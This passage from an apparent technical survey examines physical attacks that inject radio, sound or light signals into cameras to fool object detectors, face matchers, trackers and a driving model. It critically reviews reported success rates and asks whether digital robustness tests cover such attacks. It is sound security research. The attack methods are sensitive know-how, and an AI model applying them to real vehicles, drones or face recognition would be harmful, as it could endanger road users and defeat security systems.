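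Of the attacks, 77.2% hid objects, 60.0% created false objects, and 27.8% changed labels. One picture could show all three effects. With two face detectors and three other cameras, the success rates were 80.4% and 76.3%. The detectors missed a face in 63.4% of these attacks and reported a false one in 15.0%.

These rates are high partly because the criterion for success is easy to meet. A street photograph may contain a dozen vehicles, and missing a distant parked car counts as much as missing the car directly ahead. A success rate of 98.5% therefore does not mean that Faster R-CNN was wrong about 98.5% of the objects.

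The researchers mostly counted any error as a success, but in a smaller trial they aimed for particular errors, such as making a detector mistake a traffic light for a stop sign. They looked for a suitable band in software, then reproduced it on a camera. This worked in ideal conditions, but the camera's automatic settings sometimes changed the colours enough to alter the detector's output. They also produced all three kinds of error with a dashboard camera mounted in a vehicle, and reported examples but no success rates.

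### Mean average precision and the rainbow study

Later studies mostly use mean average precision (mAP), which reflects how many objects a detector finds and how often its reports are right. An evaluator first decides whether a box is in the right place by calculating

intersection over union = area shared by the two boxes / area covered by either box,

where one box comes from the detector and the other from a human annotator. At a threshold of 0.5, a box of the right size can be off to one side by about a third of its width and still count as correct.

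Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. A detector gives each report a confidence score. If the evaluator accepts less confident reports, recall rises but precision usually falls. Plotting precision p against recall r gives a curve, and average precision is the area under it:

AP = ∫ p(r) dr, for r from 0 to 1.

mAP is the mean of the average precision over all object classes. mAP@0.5 uses an overlap threshold of 0.5, while mAP@0.5:0.95 averages the results at ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so more accurate boxes score higher.

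In their 2025 rainbow study, Zhang and colleagues applied this measure to the translucent rainbow bands, which appear without any lost rows. They displayed 93 street scenes on a 4K screen, filmed each with and without interference, and labeled the people, vehicles and traffic lights by hand. They tested four YOLO models, Faster R-CNN and DETR, which is based on the transformer architecture also used in language models.

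| Detector | Precision: normal → attacked | Recall: normal → attacked | mAP@0.5: normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| yolo5nu | 0.753 → 0.628 | 0.719 → 0.513 | 0.775 → 0.632 |
| yolo8n | 0.736 → 0.810 | 0.750 → 0.555 | 0.797 → 0.684 |
| yolo10n | 0.745 → 0.667 | 0.774 → 0.607 | 0.820 → 0.672 |
| yolo11n | 0.784 → 0.678 | 0.709 → 0.550 | 0.774 → 0.647 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.501 → 0.492 | 0.742 → 0.735 | 0.832 → 0.793 |
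| DETR | 0.307 → 0.284 | 0.745 → 0.702 | 0.724 → 0.657 |

Under attack, yolo8n made far fewer reports and a larger share of them were correct, so its precision rose even though it missed more objects. If its figures applied to a street with 100 real objects, it would normally find 75 and make about 27 false reports. Under attack, it would find 55 or 56 and make about 13 false reports. For a vehicle, the roughly 20 additional missed objects would matter more than the improved precision. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) suggests that precision could rise because nobody had optimised the interference against a model.

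Faster R-CNN lost only 0.039 in mAP@0.5, the smallest drop of the six detectors, although it was the most fragile in *GlitchHiker*. The two results are compatible because the distortions and the measures differ. A translucent band leaves the outlines underneath visible in their original positions, whereas a lost row replaces the colours and moves the picture. *GlitchHiker* also counts an attack as successful if it causes one wrong object, which has little effect on mAP.

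The rainbow study also doesn't show that the two-stage design is safer. All four YOLO models were "nano" versions, the smallest in their families, while this Faster R-CNN used a large network to extract features, so size may explain the results as much as design does. The study covers one type of sensor. It uses 93 scenes and gives no margins of error, so the small differences between detectors deserve little weight.

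### Coloured bands in traffic scenes

In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined which driving conditions make the purple bands most harmful. They used 10,000 photographs from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes, and added the bands in software, without physical interference. They defined mild damage as 1 to 6 bands, moderate as 7 to 12 and severe as 13 to 20, based on earlier physical experiments.

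Three models each detected vehicles and marked the area where a car could drive in these pictures. In clear weather, one of them, HybridNets, detected vehicles with an mAP@0.5 of 0.755 when the pictures had no bands. This fell to 0.647 with mild damage, 0.439 with moderate damage and 0.250 with severe damage.

The type of road made more difference than the weather. On highways, vehicle detection fell by an average of 22% with mild damage, 53% with moderate and 71% with severe, compared with 10%, 36% and 59% on city streets. Liao and colleagues suggest that cluttered streets make a model rely on finer details, which makes it harder to disrupt, but they did not test this explanation separately. Vehicles on a highway may also be further away and so appear smaller, in which case a band can cover more of each one.

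Marking the drivable area was much more robust, with average falls of 1% to 3% for mild damage and 11% to 14% for severe damage. One likely reason is that roads are mostly grey, which the colour swap does not change. Some errors were still serious. In one example, the model marked the oncoming lane as drivable, and in another it missed much of the drivable area. The researchers did not report how often such errors occurred.

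*Out of Sight, Out of Track* also imitates electromagnetic damage in software, and uses it to attack models that track objects from frame to frame.

### Filming a screen and filming a street

*GlitchHiker* and the rainbow study both tested detectors mainly on camera images of photographs shown on a screen. This lets researchers capture the same scene with and without interference, and any blur or colour cast from the screen affects both versions. But a screen is flat, so every object is equally far from the lens, and it can't reproduce the brightness range between deep shadow and direct sunlight. A still photograph also contains no movement for a rolling shutter to distort, and another camera's ISP has already processed it.

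Brightness could affect the result. In the barcode tests on CCD cameras, the same noise did far less harm when a longer exposure gave more contrast. Lost rows should depend less on lighting, because the error occurs after digitisation, but a badly lit car may still be harder for a detector to recognise through the resulting band.

In *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) set up a camera on a bridge over a road with slow traffic and took two photographs in quick succession, the second with interference. They collected 94 such pairs and compared them with 85 pairs from *GlitchHiker*, which were filmed from a monitor. They tested three object detectors before and after fine-tuning (further training on pictures from the intended setting).

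| Detector | Pictures | mAP with general training: normal → attacked | mAP after fine-tuning: normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Street | 16.0% → 10.9% | 67.6% → 50.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Monitor | 25.4% → 16.0% | 69.9% → 42.8% |
| YOLOv8 | Street | 26.9% → 21.0% | 68.0% → 31.1% |
| YOLOv8 | Monitor | 28.5% → 26.8% | 81.9% → 37.3% |
| Co-DETR | Street | 31.6% → 26.8% | 90.3% → 88.4% |
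| Co-DETR | Monitor | 32.4% → 31.8% | 89.1% → 87.7% |

The bands also harmed detection when the camera filmed a real street instead of a laboratory monitor. With general training, YOLOv8 lost more detection performance on the street than on the monitor, while Faster R-CNN lost less. After fine-tuning, both models lost less on the street. These results show no consistent bias from filming a monitor, but the two collections also differ in scenes, viewing angle and interference, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the screen.

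Zhang and colleagues conclude that Co-DETR resists the attack, perhaps because of its transformer design, but the evidence for this is weaker than the fine-tuned results suggest. After fine-tuning, Co-DETR lost less than two points in both collections. However, the researchers fine-tuned the detectors on the undamaged pictures from the same two collections and describe no scenes held back for testing. Co-DETR may therefore have recognised the damaged pictures partly because it had learned from almost identical clean ones. With general training, it lost 4.8 points on the street pictures, about as much as Faster R-CNN's 5.1 and not far from YOLOv8's 5.9.

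Fine-tuning also caused YOLOv8 to detect 34 nonexistent trucks in the attacked street pictures. The researchers think it misidentified large discoloured areas as parts of a truck.

### Face recognition and power supplies

In 2026 Fitzsimmons and Czajka extended the tests from face detection, which finds a face in a picture, to face recognition, which identifies whose face it is. They directed interference at the front camera of an unopened commercial smartphone with a CMOS sensor. Vertical lines with changing colours drifted across the picture. They believe the interference disturbed the timing of the readout, which would be a different effect from the lost rows in *GlitchHiker*.

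They displayed photographs of 50 people on a laptop and recorded an eight-second clip of each, with and without interference. They then tested seven face matchers, which turn a picture into a list of numbers and accept two pictures as the same person if the lists are close enough. The main measure was the false non-match rate, the share of same-person pairs that a matcher failed to match.

The results differed widely between matchers. At the strictest setting, which should accept only 0.1% of pairs of different people, the error rate rose from 0.66% to 100% for a matcher based on DINOv3, a general-purpose image model from Meta that is not specialized for faces. The error rate of VeriLook, a commercial product, rose from 0% to 22% because it failed on every frame for 11 of the 50 people. Three other matchers had error rates between 5% and 6%, which rose to about 8%. The remaining two, *buffalo_l*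 and *antelopev2*, made no errors in either condition.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka count the attack as successful against five of the seven matchers, but the evidence for three of these is weak. Their error rates rose by much less than the variation between samples, and at a less strict setting the error rate of one of them, GhostFaceNet, fell slightly under attack. The strictest setting is also uncertain, because the researchers chose it using 1,225 pairs of different people, and 0.1% of that is about one pair.

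The researchers recommend matchers trained with ArcFace, a method that pushes the lists for different people further apart. Both unaffected matchers used it, but so did GhostFaceNet, a much smaller model that was affected. With only three examples, it is hard to separate the effect of the training method from the effects of model size and training data. The test also compared frames from the same clip with each other. A phone would compare a corrupted picture with a clean one stored earlier, so these error rates do not directly predict how often its owner would be locked out.

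*CamPI*, also from 2026, describes an attack that takes another route into the camera, injecting stripes through the power supply. The attack uses a software model of the stripes to optimise them against a vision model. The resulting adversarial example enters through the camera's hardware and leaves no visible mark on the scene.

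## Sound and light as ways into the camera

Radio interference enters a camera through its wiring, while sound can enter through the parts that stabilize the picture and light through the lens. Sound mostly blurs the picture. Light can blind the sensor, leave stripes across the frame or disrupt how the camera combines exposures. Researchers have made vision models miss objects with both, but many of the highest success rates come from simulations or from equipment placed close to the camera.

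### How a stabiliser can blur a still scene

A picture blurs if the camera moves during the exposure, because light from one point in the scene then reaches several pixels. Ji and colleagues describe three kinds of stabiliser that reduce this blur: an optical stabiliser shifts the lens or the image chip, a mechanical one moves the whole camera, and a digital one corrects the image in software. Stabilisers commonly use two motion sensors, an accelerometer for changes in speed and a gyroscope for rotation.

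Sound that makes the tiny moving parts of these sensors resonate can produce a false reading of movement. The stabiliser then moves the opposite way, as it would for a real shake, and blurs a picture that would otherwise have been sharp.

Suppose the false reading is a constant acceleration a and the exposure lasts for a time T. A stabiliser that corrects for it perfectly moves by ½aT², so twice the exposure time gives four times the movement. If the image slides through N positions during the exposure, each pixel records an average:

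blurred value at pixel i = (1/N) × [ I(i + d₁) + I(i + d₂) + … + I(i + d_N) ],

where I is the sharp image and d₁ to d_N are the shifts. A thin bright line with the values 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 becomes 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 if it passes over all five pixels. The total amount of light is unchanged, but the edges have gone.

Blur can also produce false objects, because it mixes neighbouring pixels into new shapes and colours. In an early trial, Ji and colleagues applied ordinary photo-editing blur to driving pictures. As the blur increased, a detector stopped detecting a car it had first found with near certainty. Other blurs made it label an empty part of a picture as a person, a boat or a car.

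### Poltergeist in simulation and in a moving car

Ji and colleagues then searched for the most harmful blur that an attacker could produce by manipulating the stabiliser. They assumed the attacker doesn't know how the detector works but can see its labels and confidence scores and study a camera of the same model. In the simulations, they blurred 200 pictures from BDD100K and 200 from KITTI, another collection of driving scenes. They tested YOLOv3, YOLOv4, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and the detector from Apollo, a self-driving system.

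| Goal | Success in simulation, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Hide an object | 100% throughout |
| Create an object of any class | 69.5% to 97.9% |
| Create an object of a chosen class | 16.6% to 46.2% |
| Change a label to any other | 67.0% to 99.6% |
| Change a label to a chosen one | 16.6% to 34.1% |

Hiding objects is the least surprising result, since enough blur removes any outline. How often the researchers could create a chosen object depended heavily on its class. They created false cars in 57.5% to 90.5% of attempts, but false stop signs in at most 16.5%, and usually fewer than 6%. Weather, road type and camera resolution made little difference to the Faster R-CNN results. Creating and altering objects worked slightly less well at night, when there were more dark pixels to mix.

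For the physical tests, the researchers mounted a phone in a car and drove slowly around a city. They placed a speaker about ten centimetres from the phone, recorded a five-second video for each attack and ran Faster R-CNN on each video's 150 frames.

| Scene | Hiding | Creating | Altering |
|---|---|---|---|
| City lane | Person: 98.1% | Truck: 17.1% | Car to bus: 81.4% |
| City crossroad | Car: 100% | Bus: 75.7% | Car to boat: 54.4% |
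| Tunnel | Car: 100% | Truck: 43.9% | Traffic light to person: 15.0% |
| Campus road | Car: 95.2% | Person: 37.9% | Car to person: 21.7% |

Hiding objects worked almost as well as in simulation, but success at creating and altering objects varied widely. Each percentage comes from a single video, and neighbouring frames are very similar, so the table is closer to 12 trials than to 1,800. The researchers also chose a different target for almost every scene, which makes it impossible to tell how much of the variation comes from the scene.

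Ji and colleagues did not test a camera built into a vehicle, or whether the errors would change how a vehicle drives. Their simulation assumed a stabiliser that corrects exactly for the motion it registers, while real products use more complicated methods. They write that it is unclear which current products are at risk. Accidental interference of this kind is probably rare, because speech, white noise and various tones at the same volume had little effect on the phone's motion sensor.

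A journal version, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (2023), extends the tests to two lane detectors, which find the markings a car should stay between.

### Sound from a laser, a shaken webcam and a drone

Speakers spread their sound widely and affect motion sensors only at short range. In the work-in-progress paper *WIP*, Shamsi, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024) tried to overcome this by making sound with a pulsed laser. An intense pulse can turn a spot in the air or on the target's surface into plasma, which emits a sound wave. Both methods disturbed a gyroscope on a test board. On a complete drone, the camera's picture blurred visibly only when the laser burned the drone itself. Sound made in the air was too weak, partly because thick plastic and metal surround the drone's gyroscope.

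The researchers then estimated the effect on vision models in software. They copied the blur from the drone's video onto stored pictures and used a speaker to imitate a more powerful laser. They report that mAP@0.5:0.95 for YOLOv8 fell by an average of 41.1% across two datasets.

That average needs some caution. The published laser scores are identical for both datasets on all four measures, to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error. Many scores also rise at a stricter overlap threshold, where average precision should stay the same or fall. But the blur from the speaker caused falls of 34% to 44%, so the approximate size of the effect doesn't depend on the laser scores.

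Two larger detectors from the R-CNN family lost only 14% and 19% under the laser blur. Each has more than 60 million parameters (values learned in training), compared with 3.2 million for this version of YOLOv8. Shamsi and colleagues suggest that larger models are more resilient. But they tested the larger models on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from those of design and subject matter.

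Sound can also disturb a camera that has no stabiliser. Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026), in *Giving AI a Headache*, used audible sound to shake a webcam while it filmed 100 COCO pictures on a monitor. They suspect the lens moved, because an autofocus lens is light and needs some freedom to slide. At the most disruptive pitches, YOLO11's detection rate fell by nearly 10% and its average confidence by more than 7%. The model also mislabelled some objects and reported others that weren't there.

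The researchers propose that low sounds could reach cameras from further away than ultrasound, but this experiment doesn't test that, because they fixed the webcam rigidly to the speaker and the vibration passed directly between them. They define the detection rate as the share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, so an object that the model missed completely may not lower the rate. The study covers one model of camera.

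*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used sound to turn a drone's camera rather than blur its picture. A drone's camera usually hangs from a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps it steady. The sound causes false motion readings, which make the gimbal swing. Tracking software relies on objects moving smoothly from one frame to the next, so a sudden change of view can make it follow the wrong object.

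In simulations with two commercial gimbals and five trackers, the tracking software switched to the attacker's chosen target in 75.0% of trials and lost its target in another 18.6%. In bench and flight tests with a commercial drone, the attack succeeded 95.5% of the time overall. The conditions favour the attacker, who studies an identical gimbal in advance and, in the main threat model, attaches a sound source and a motion sensor to the drone. The scenes also contain no other objects near the two possible targets. Li and colleagues also tested the attack with weaker requirements, but consider an attached device the most reliable.

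### A printed patch that needs a blur

*TPatch*, a later paper that shares some authors with *Poltergeist*, combines injected blur with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes a model produce a wrong output. It optimises the patch to have no effect on a clear picture and to cause an error when a particular blur appears. An attacker could leave the patch at the roadside and affect only one chosen vehicle.

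In simulation, combining the patch with the blur hid objects in 88.4% of attempts and created false ones in 91.9%, averaged over three detectors. An attempt counted as a success only if the patch also had no effect without the blur. In tests with a small self-driving vehicle that used a phone as its camera, the rates were 100% for hiding objects and 86.4% for creating false ones when the researchers knew the detector's design. Both vehicle rates come from the best run of 150 consecutive frames in each video, so they overstate success over the vehicle's whole approach.

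Similar blur without the patch hid a stop sign in only 3.3% of frames. This is compatible with the much higher hiding rates in *Poltergeist*, which optimised the blur for each scene. *TPatch* instead chose a blur that was easy to produce and optimised the patch to suit it. An injected signal that does little harm by itself can therefore still matter when combined with a patch.

### Glare and stripes

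A bright light aimed at a lens can saturate the photodiodes, leaving a white area with no detail. *They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) explains that this attack is crude because the picture changes suddenly, which simple software can detect. In bright surroundings, the glare may also cover only part of the frame and leave the rest usable.

Flickering light has a more selective effect on a camera with a rolling shutter. Let A(t) be the brightness of the added light at time t, and suppose that row r starts its exposure at time t_r and gathers light for a time T. The row then receives

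extra light in row r = ∫ A(t) dt, for t from t_r to t_r + T.

A global shutter exposes every row at once, so t_r is the same for all rows and a flash brightens them equally. Under a rolling shutter, a flash brightens only the rows that are gathering light at that moment, which produces a stripe.

Exposures of neighbouring rows usually overlap, which limits how thin a stripe can be. If each row starts one unit of time after the row above and gathers light for ten units, about ten rows are gathering light at any moment, and even an extremely short flash brightens all of them. Longer exposures make the stripes wider. The stripes stay still if the flashes are synchronised with the camera's frames, and otherwise drift up or down the picture.

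Köhler and colleagues produced such stripes with a laser in all seven CMOS cameras they tested, which included webcams, home security cameras and a phone. A CCD camera with a global shutter showed none. To measure the effect on object detectors, they recorded stripes from one surveillance camera in near darkness and overlaid them on stored driving and surveillance video, producing about seven million altered frames.

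They summarise that up to 75% of objects were hidden, but their detailed figures reach 65% for Faster R-CNN and 90% for SSD, a faster but less accurate detector. An object counts as hidden if the detector found it in the original frame but not in the altered one. The overlay reproduces real stripes, but not how a camera would adjust its exposure and colours to the added light in the same scene.

The same study compared stripes with glare by measuring how much each frame differed from the one before it. With the threshold set to avoid false alarms, one similarity measure detected every blinding attack but only 6.55% of striped frames, even in the case the researchers considered least favourable to the attacker. Stripes were easier to detect when the light stayed on longer. The researchers looked only at differences between frames, so a person, or software designed to look for stripes, might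 still notice them.

The other rolling-shutter study of 2021, by Sayles and colleagues, used lighting that the attacker controlled and scenes with a single object. Köhler and colleagues allowed for ordinary surroundings with many objects, but their attacker could not see the camera's output, so the stripes fell in random places and the attacker could not target a particular object.

### Lasers, traffic lights and another patch

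A traffic light is an unusually good target for coloured stripes because its meaning depends on colour. In *Rolling Colors* (2022), Yan and colleagues used a laser and the rolling shutter to put such stripes into a camera's picture of a traffic light. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) reports that this fooled traffic-light recognition, and that making green look red worked better than making red look green. The less successful change is the more dangerous one, because a false green could send a car into crossing traffic, while a false red can cause a needless stop.

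*L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used laser stripes instead of blur to activate a printed patch. It reports an average success rate of 91.9% at 50 metres, compared with 59% for *TPatch* at 7 metres. This comparison overstates the difference in reliability, because 7 metres was the greatest distance tested in *TPatch*. At 5 metres, the *TPatch* patch hid objects in 100% of frames and created them in 98%, each over the best run of 50 frames.

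The difference in range is more convincing, since a laser beam stays narrow while sound spreads out. But light scatters inside the lens in ways that depend on its angle, so real stripes differ from simple simulations. Liu and colleagues found that their success depended heavily on how well they modelled this scattering. They also assumed that the attacker could study the same camera model and knew the vision model, or a similar one, in detail.

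### Added light that darkens a picture

Many cameras take several pictures in quick succession with different exposure times and merge them. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and long ones preserve it in dark areas. This technique, a form of high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, works only if the lighting stays roughly constant between exposures.

Suppose one exposure lasts 1 unit of time and another lasts 8. A surface of brightness 10 gives readings of 10 and 80, and dividing each by its exposure time gives a brightness estimate of 10 both times. If a flash adds 80 to the long exposure alone, the second estimate becomes 160 / 8 = 20. The merging software must then combine estimates of 10 and 20, and the result depends on the manufacturer's method, which is usually secret.

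In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused such disagreements with pulsed light. They compared pulsed light with steady light and irregular flashing on seven cameras, six of which had HDR or related processing. The pulses made 50.0% of frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% from a Wyze security camera at least 80% darker than under steady light. No frames from the other four HDR cameras darkened this much. Some of those cameras mainly produced brighter pictures, and one lost contrast in parts of the frame.

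The choice of baseline makes these percentages look more dramatic. In one example from the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 11.2 in the dim room, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under the pulses. The pulses therefore left the picture only slightly darker than it was with no added light, though it is still striking that extra light did not brighten it. The camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials with the pulses, but in none under the other two lighting conditions.

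The seventh camera did not use HDR, yet 27.0% of its frames became at least 50% darker than under steady light. Only 1.0% became at least 80% darker. This supports Domeke and colleagues' view that HDR accounts for the most extreme darkening, but it also shows that pulsed light can disturb other parts of a camera's processing.

They also tested a driver-assistance camera in a parked car, with the light a few metres directly in front of it. The area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23.0% of frames, and in the worst frame its contrast with the background fell by 90.8%. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare around them. The system's display normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object was in the way, but it showed neither while the light was pulsing. The researchers could not see the system's internal decisions, so they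 do not conclude that it failed to detect the objects.

Daylight greatly weakened the effect. In simulation, brightness changed by less than about 8% during the day, even at the closest distances, while some night scenes went almost black. Greater distance and a less direct aim also weakened the effect.

### Exploiting the sensor or changing the scene

Light that shines directly into the lens is injection, because it alters the picture without altering the objects in view. Light that strikes an object first is harder to classify, but a practical check is whether other kinds of camera in the same place would record the same false detail.

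In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), researchers shone flickering light on a traffic sign. A rolling-shutter camera recorded coloured stripes that a global-shutter camera would not show. The attack resembles earlier work by Sayles and colleagues and counts as injection by reflection. To keep the stripes still on the sign, the attacker has to synchronise the flicker with the camera.

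In *Invisible Reflections* (2024), infrared laser light also reached the camera by reflecting off a traffic sign. Drivers can't see infrared, but many cameras respond to it, so this attack too exploits the sensor. The researchers tested a certified defence, which wrongly certified at least 33.5% of cases. A certificate covers only a set of perturbations, and reflected infrared light may fall outside it.

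By contrast, *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks* (2024) describes aiming a laser at a traffic light, whose own reflectors scatter the beam, so the lamp looks different to people as well as to cameras. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, also changed the scene, using targeted lighting to disrupt robots.

| Optical method | Cameras that would record the false detail | Does it exploit the sensor? |
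|---|---|---|
| Strong light into the lens | Any camera that the light enters directly | Yes, through saturation |
| Flickering light into the lens | Those with a rolling shutter | Yes |
| Pulsed light during HDR capture | Mainly those that merge successive exposures | Yes |
| Flickering light on a sign | Those with a rolling shutter | Yes, by reflection |
| Infrared light on a sign | Those that respond to infrared | Yes, by reflection |
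| Visible laser on a traffic light | All ordinary colour cameras | No, the scene changes |
| Targeted lighting around a robot | All ordinary colour cameras | No, the scene changes |

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) examines passive changes to the lens. A scratch sends no energy into the camera, so it is physical tampering, like the camera sticker, and belongs in neither the sound nor the light group.

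### Sound, light and radio waves compared

The three channels require access to different parts of a camera. Radio waves have to reach a cable or a readout circuit but don't need a view through the lens. Sound has to reach a motion sensor or shake the lens, and the device's body may shield these parts. Light enters easily through the lens but needs a clear line of sight to the camera or to an object in view. In conference slides on *L-HAWK*, Liu (2025) gives attack distances of less than 7 metres for ultrasound and more than 30 metres for lasers, though these describe particular demonstrations, not physical limits.

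| | Radio waves | Sound | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must reach | Cable, power supply or readout circuit | Motion sensor or moving lens | Lens, or an object in view |
| Control over the picture | Recognisable pictures in CCDs; mostly bands, noise and lost rows in CMOS cameras | Direction and strength of blur, or where the camera points | Size and colour of stripes, sometimes their position |
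| Visible at the scene | No | No, and ultrasound is inaudible | Often, but not with infrared |
| Visible in the picture | Often as coloured bands, sometimes only as faint noise | As blur or a sudden change of view | As glare, stripes or unusual brightness |

Light can give an attacker the finest control over a CMOS camera. Man and colleagues used a projector to place a recognisable stop sign in a lens reflection. Stripes give much less precise control, particularly if the attacker can't see the camera's output.

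Sound gives the least control over individual pixels, because the blur affects the whole frame. Ji and colleagues still hid almost every object they targeted, because a model can fail without changes tailored to individual pixels. Their success rates are not directly comparable with those for stripes or coloured bands, because *Poltergeist* counts successful attacks on chosen objects, the laser study counts all objects that disappear, and *GlitchHiker* counts any error in a picture.

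Obvious damage to a picture is also easier to recognise as interference. Purple bands and laser stripes are rare in ordinary footage, although faulty cables and flickering lamps can produce similar patterns. Blur is harder to identify as interference because a rough road or an unsteady hand can also cause it.

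## Does passing a digital test say anything about injected signals?

Passing a digital robustness test is at best weak evidence that a model will cope with injected signals. The case for dismissing such tests altogether has four steps:

1. A digital test covers a stated perturbation set.
2. Injected signals produce images outside that set.
3. Robustness inside the set does not imply robustness outside it.
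4. A pass is therefore no evidence about injection.

The first three statements are mostly right, though each has exceptions. The fourth does not follow from them, because a result can be evidence for something without implying it. A good mark in algebra doesn't imply a good mark in geometry, but it makes one more likely. Experiments are needed to find out whether passing a digital test likewise makes a model more likely to withstand injected signals.

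### Two senses of "evade"

Saying that injected signals "evade" digital tests can mean two things. It can mean that the signals fall outside what the tests cover, whether or not anyone intended this, just as snow evades a test that contains only fog. It can also mean that an attacker chose the signals to pass a particular check.

The purple bands in *GlitchHiker* evade digital tests only because the tests do not cover them. Evaluators run these tests on stored images, usually before anyone uses the model, so the attacker has no check to get past. When software inspects the camera's frames during use, the attacker does have a check to get past, and may choose a signal that makes a false frame look normal. The patch in *TPatch* comes close to being designed to pass digital tests, because it is optimised to do nothing in a clear picture. An evaluator who pasted it into ordinary test images would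 see no errors.

An evaluator can fix a test that merely lacks certain images by adding them. But an attacker who adapts to the test can still choose signals that a longer fixed list leaves out, so the evaluator has to search for the worst case.

### What current tests cover

Adversarial tests and certificates have a stated set of perturbations. In *ARB4WM*, for instance, Zhang and colleagues limited how much each value in the finished image could change. A corruption benchmark has no such boundary; it applies a recipe, such as random noise of a given strength, and the evaluator sees only some of the images the recipe could produce.

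*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) reports a large test of this kind on Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters. Alpamayo R1 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a type of model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. It plans a car's path for the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short explanation of its decision. The researchers altered the images from 1,996 recorded driving scenarios in eight ways.

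| Condition | Average error of the planned path | Plans that moved by more than 5 m in total | Explanations that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Noise, strength 10 | 2.01 m | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| Noise, strength 30 | 2.07 m | 48.5% | 35.0% |
| Noise, strength 50 | 2.16 m | 61.0% | 45.4% |
| Noise, strength 70 | 2.30 m | 70.6% | 52.7% |
| Darker | 2.06 m | 51.7% | 39.0% |
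| Brighter | 2.06 m | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 47.3% | 33.8% |

The average error compares the model's plan with the path the car actually took, while the next column compares it with the model's plan for the unaltered images. The strongest noise increased the average error by only 15%, but it moved most of the plans. A steady difference of only about 0.6 metres is enough to reach the 5-metre threshold, because the paper's formula combines the differences at all 64 points along the path.

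When the model's explanation changed, its plan often changed too. The total deviation averaged 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. In one example, the model went from keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead to driving on because nothing needed its attention.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj left gradient-based attacks out of their study, reasoning that fog and glare occur in routine driving and that safety standards require vehicles to cope with them. They also acknowledge that their software altered each frame independently and did not reproduce the rolling-shutter effects, hardware-specific noise or links between successive frames found in real faults. Injected signals often have these same features. Laser stripes, for example, depend on the rolling shutter and can drift steadily from frame to frame.

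The researchers also applied every alteration to all of the car's cameras at once. That is realistic for fog, but interference could affect only one camera, and the model would then receive conflicting views. In *When and How Severely*, a companion study by Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), the noise represents a fault in the sensor's readout, but the software still adds it to the pixels of recorded images.

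### Every injected frame is an array of numbers

One could object that digital and injected signals are the same to a vision model. The model receives an array of numbers, not the radio waves or sound used for the injection, and an evaluator can load the same array from a file.

This objection is correct, because a model can be fed the corrupted frame without the signal that corrupted it. If an injected frame is identical to a digital test image and the model's other inputs are the same, the model will treat the two identically. A robustness certificate likewise holds for any frame within its radius, whatever produced the change.

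The difficulty is knowing which arrays an attacker can produce. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and each can take 256 levels. The number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Let S(x) be the perturbation set around a clean image x, and let A(x) be all the frames that an attacker could cause the camera to deliver instead of x. The test covers the attack only if

A(x) ⊆ S(x),

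which means that every frame in A(x) also belongs to S(x). The evaluator chooses S(x), but A(x) depends on the camera, its image processing and the attacker's access to it. Usually nobody knows it in full.

To cover large injected changes, an evaluator needs to restrict which kinds of change S(x) allows. For example, S(x) could allow big changes to whole rows but not to every pixel independently. Simply making S(x) larger doesn't work. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, an L-infinity radius of 0.5 allows every value in any image to move to 0.5. A stop sign and a speed-limit sign can then both become the same uniform grey square, which no model can label correctly as both.

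### How large an injected change is

The distance between a clean and an injected frame is easy to calculate for a simple case. Take an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values scaled from 0 to 1, and suppose that interference changes 22 rows by 100 of the 255 levels. This affects about a tenth of the picture. The L-infinity size is

100 / 255 ≈ 0.39.

The 22 rows contain 22 × 224 × 3 = 14,784 colour values, so the L2 size is

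(100 / 255) × √14,784 ≈ 47.7.

An evaluator might use an L-infinity radius of 4/255, or about 0.016, and an L2 radius of 3. The injected change is 25 times the first radius and 16 times the second.

Smaller changes can fall within one or both limits:

| Change | L-infinity size | L2 size | Within 4/255? | Within 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 rows by 100 levels | 0.39 | 47.7 | No | No |
| One row by 29 levels | 0.11 | 2.95 | No | Yes |
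| One pixel by 100 levels | 0.39 | 0.68 | No | Yes |
| Every value by 2 levels | 0.008 | 3.04 | Yes | No, but only just |
| Every value by 1 level | 0.004 | 1.52 | Yes | Yes |

Köhler and colleagues reported controlling a CCD image down to the brightness of individual pixels, and an attacker with that control can make small changes as well as large ones. Some injected signals therefore produce images inside the set, although many attacks, including those that cause conspicuous bands and stripes, produce images outside it.

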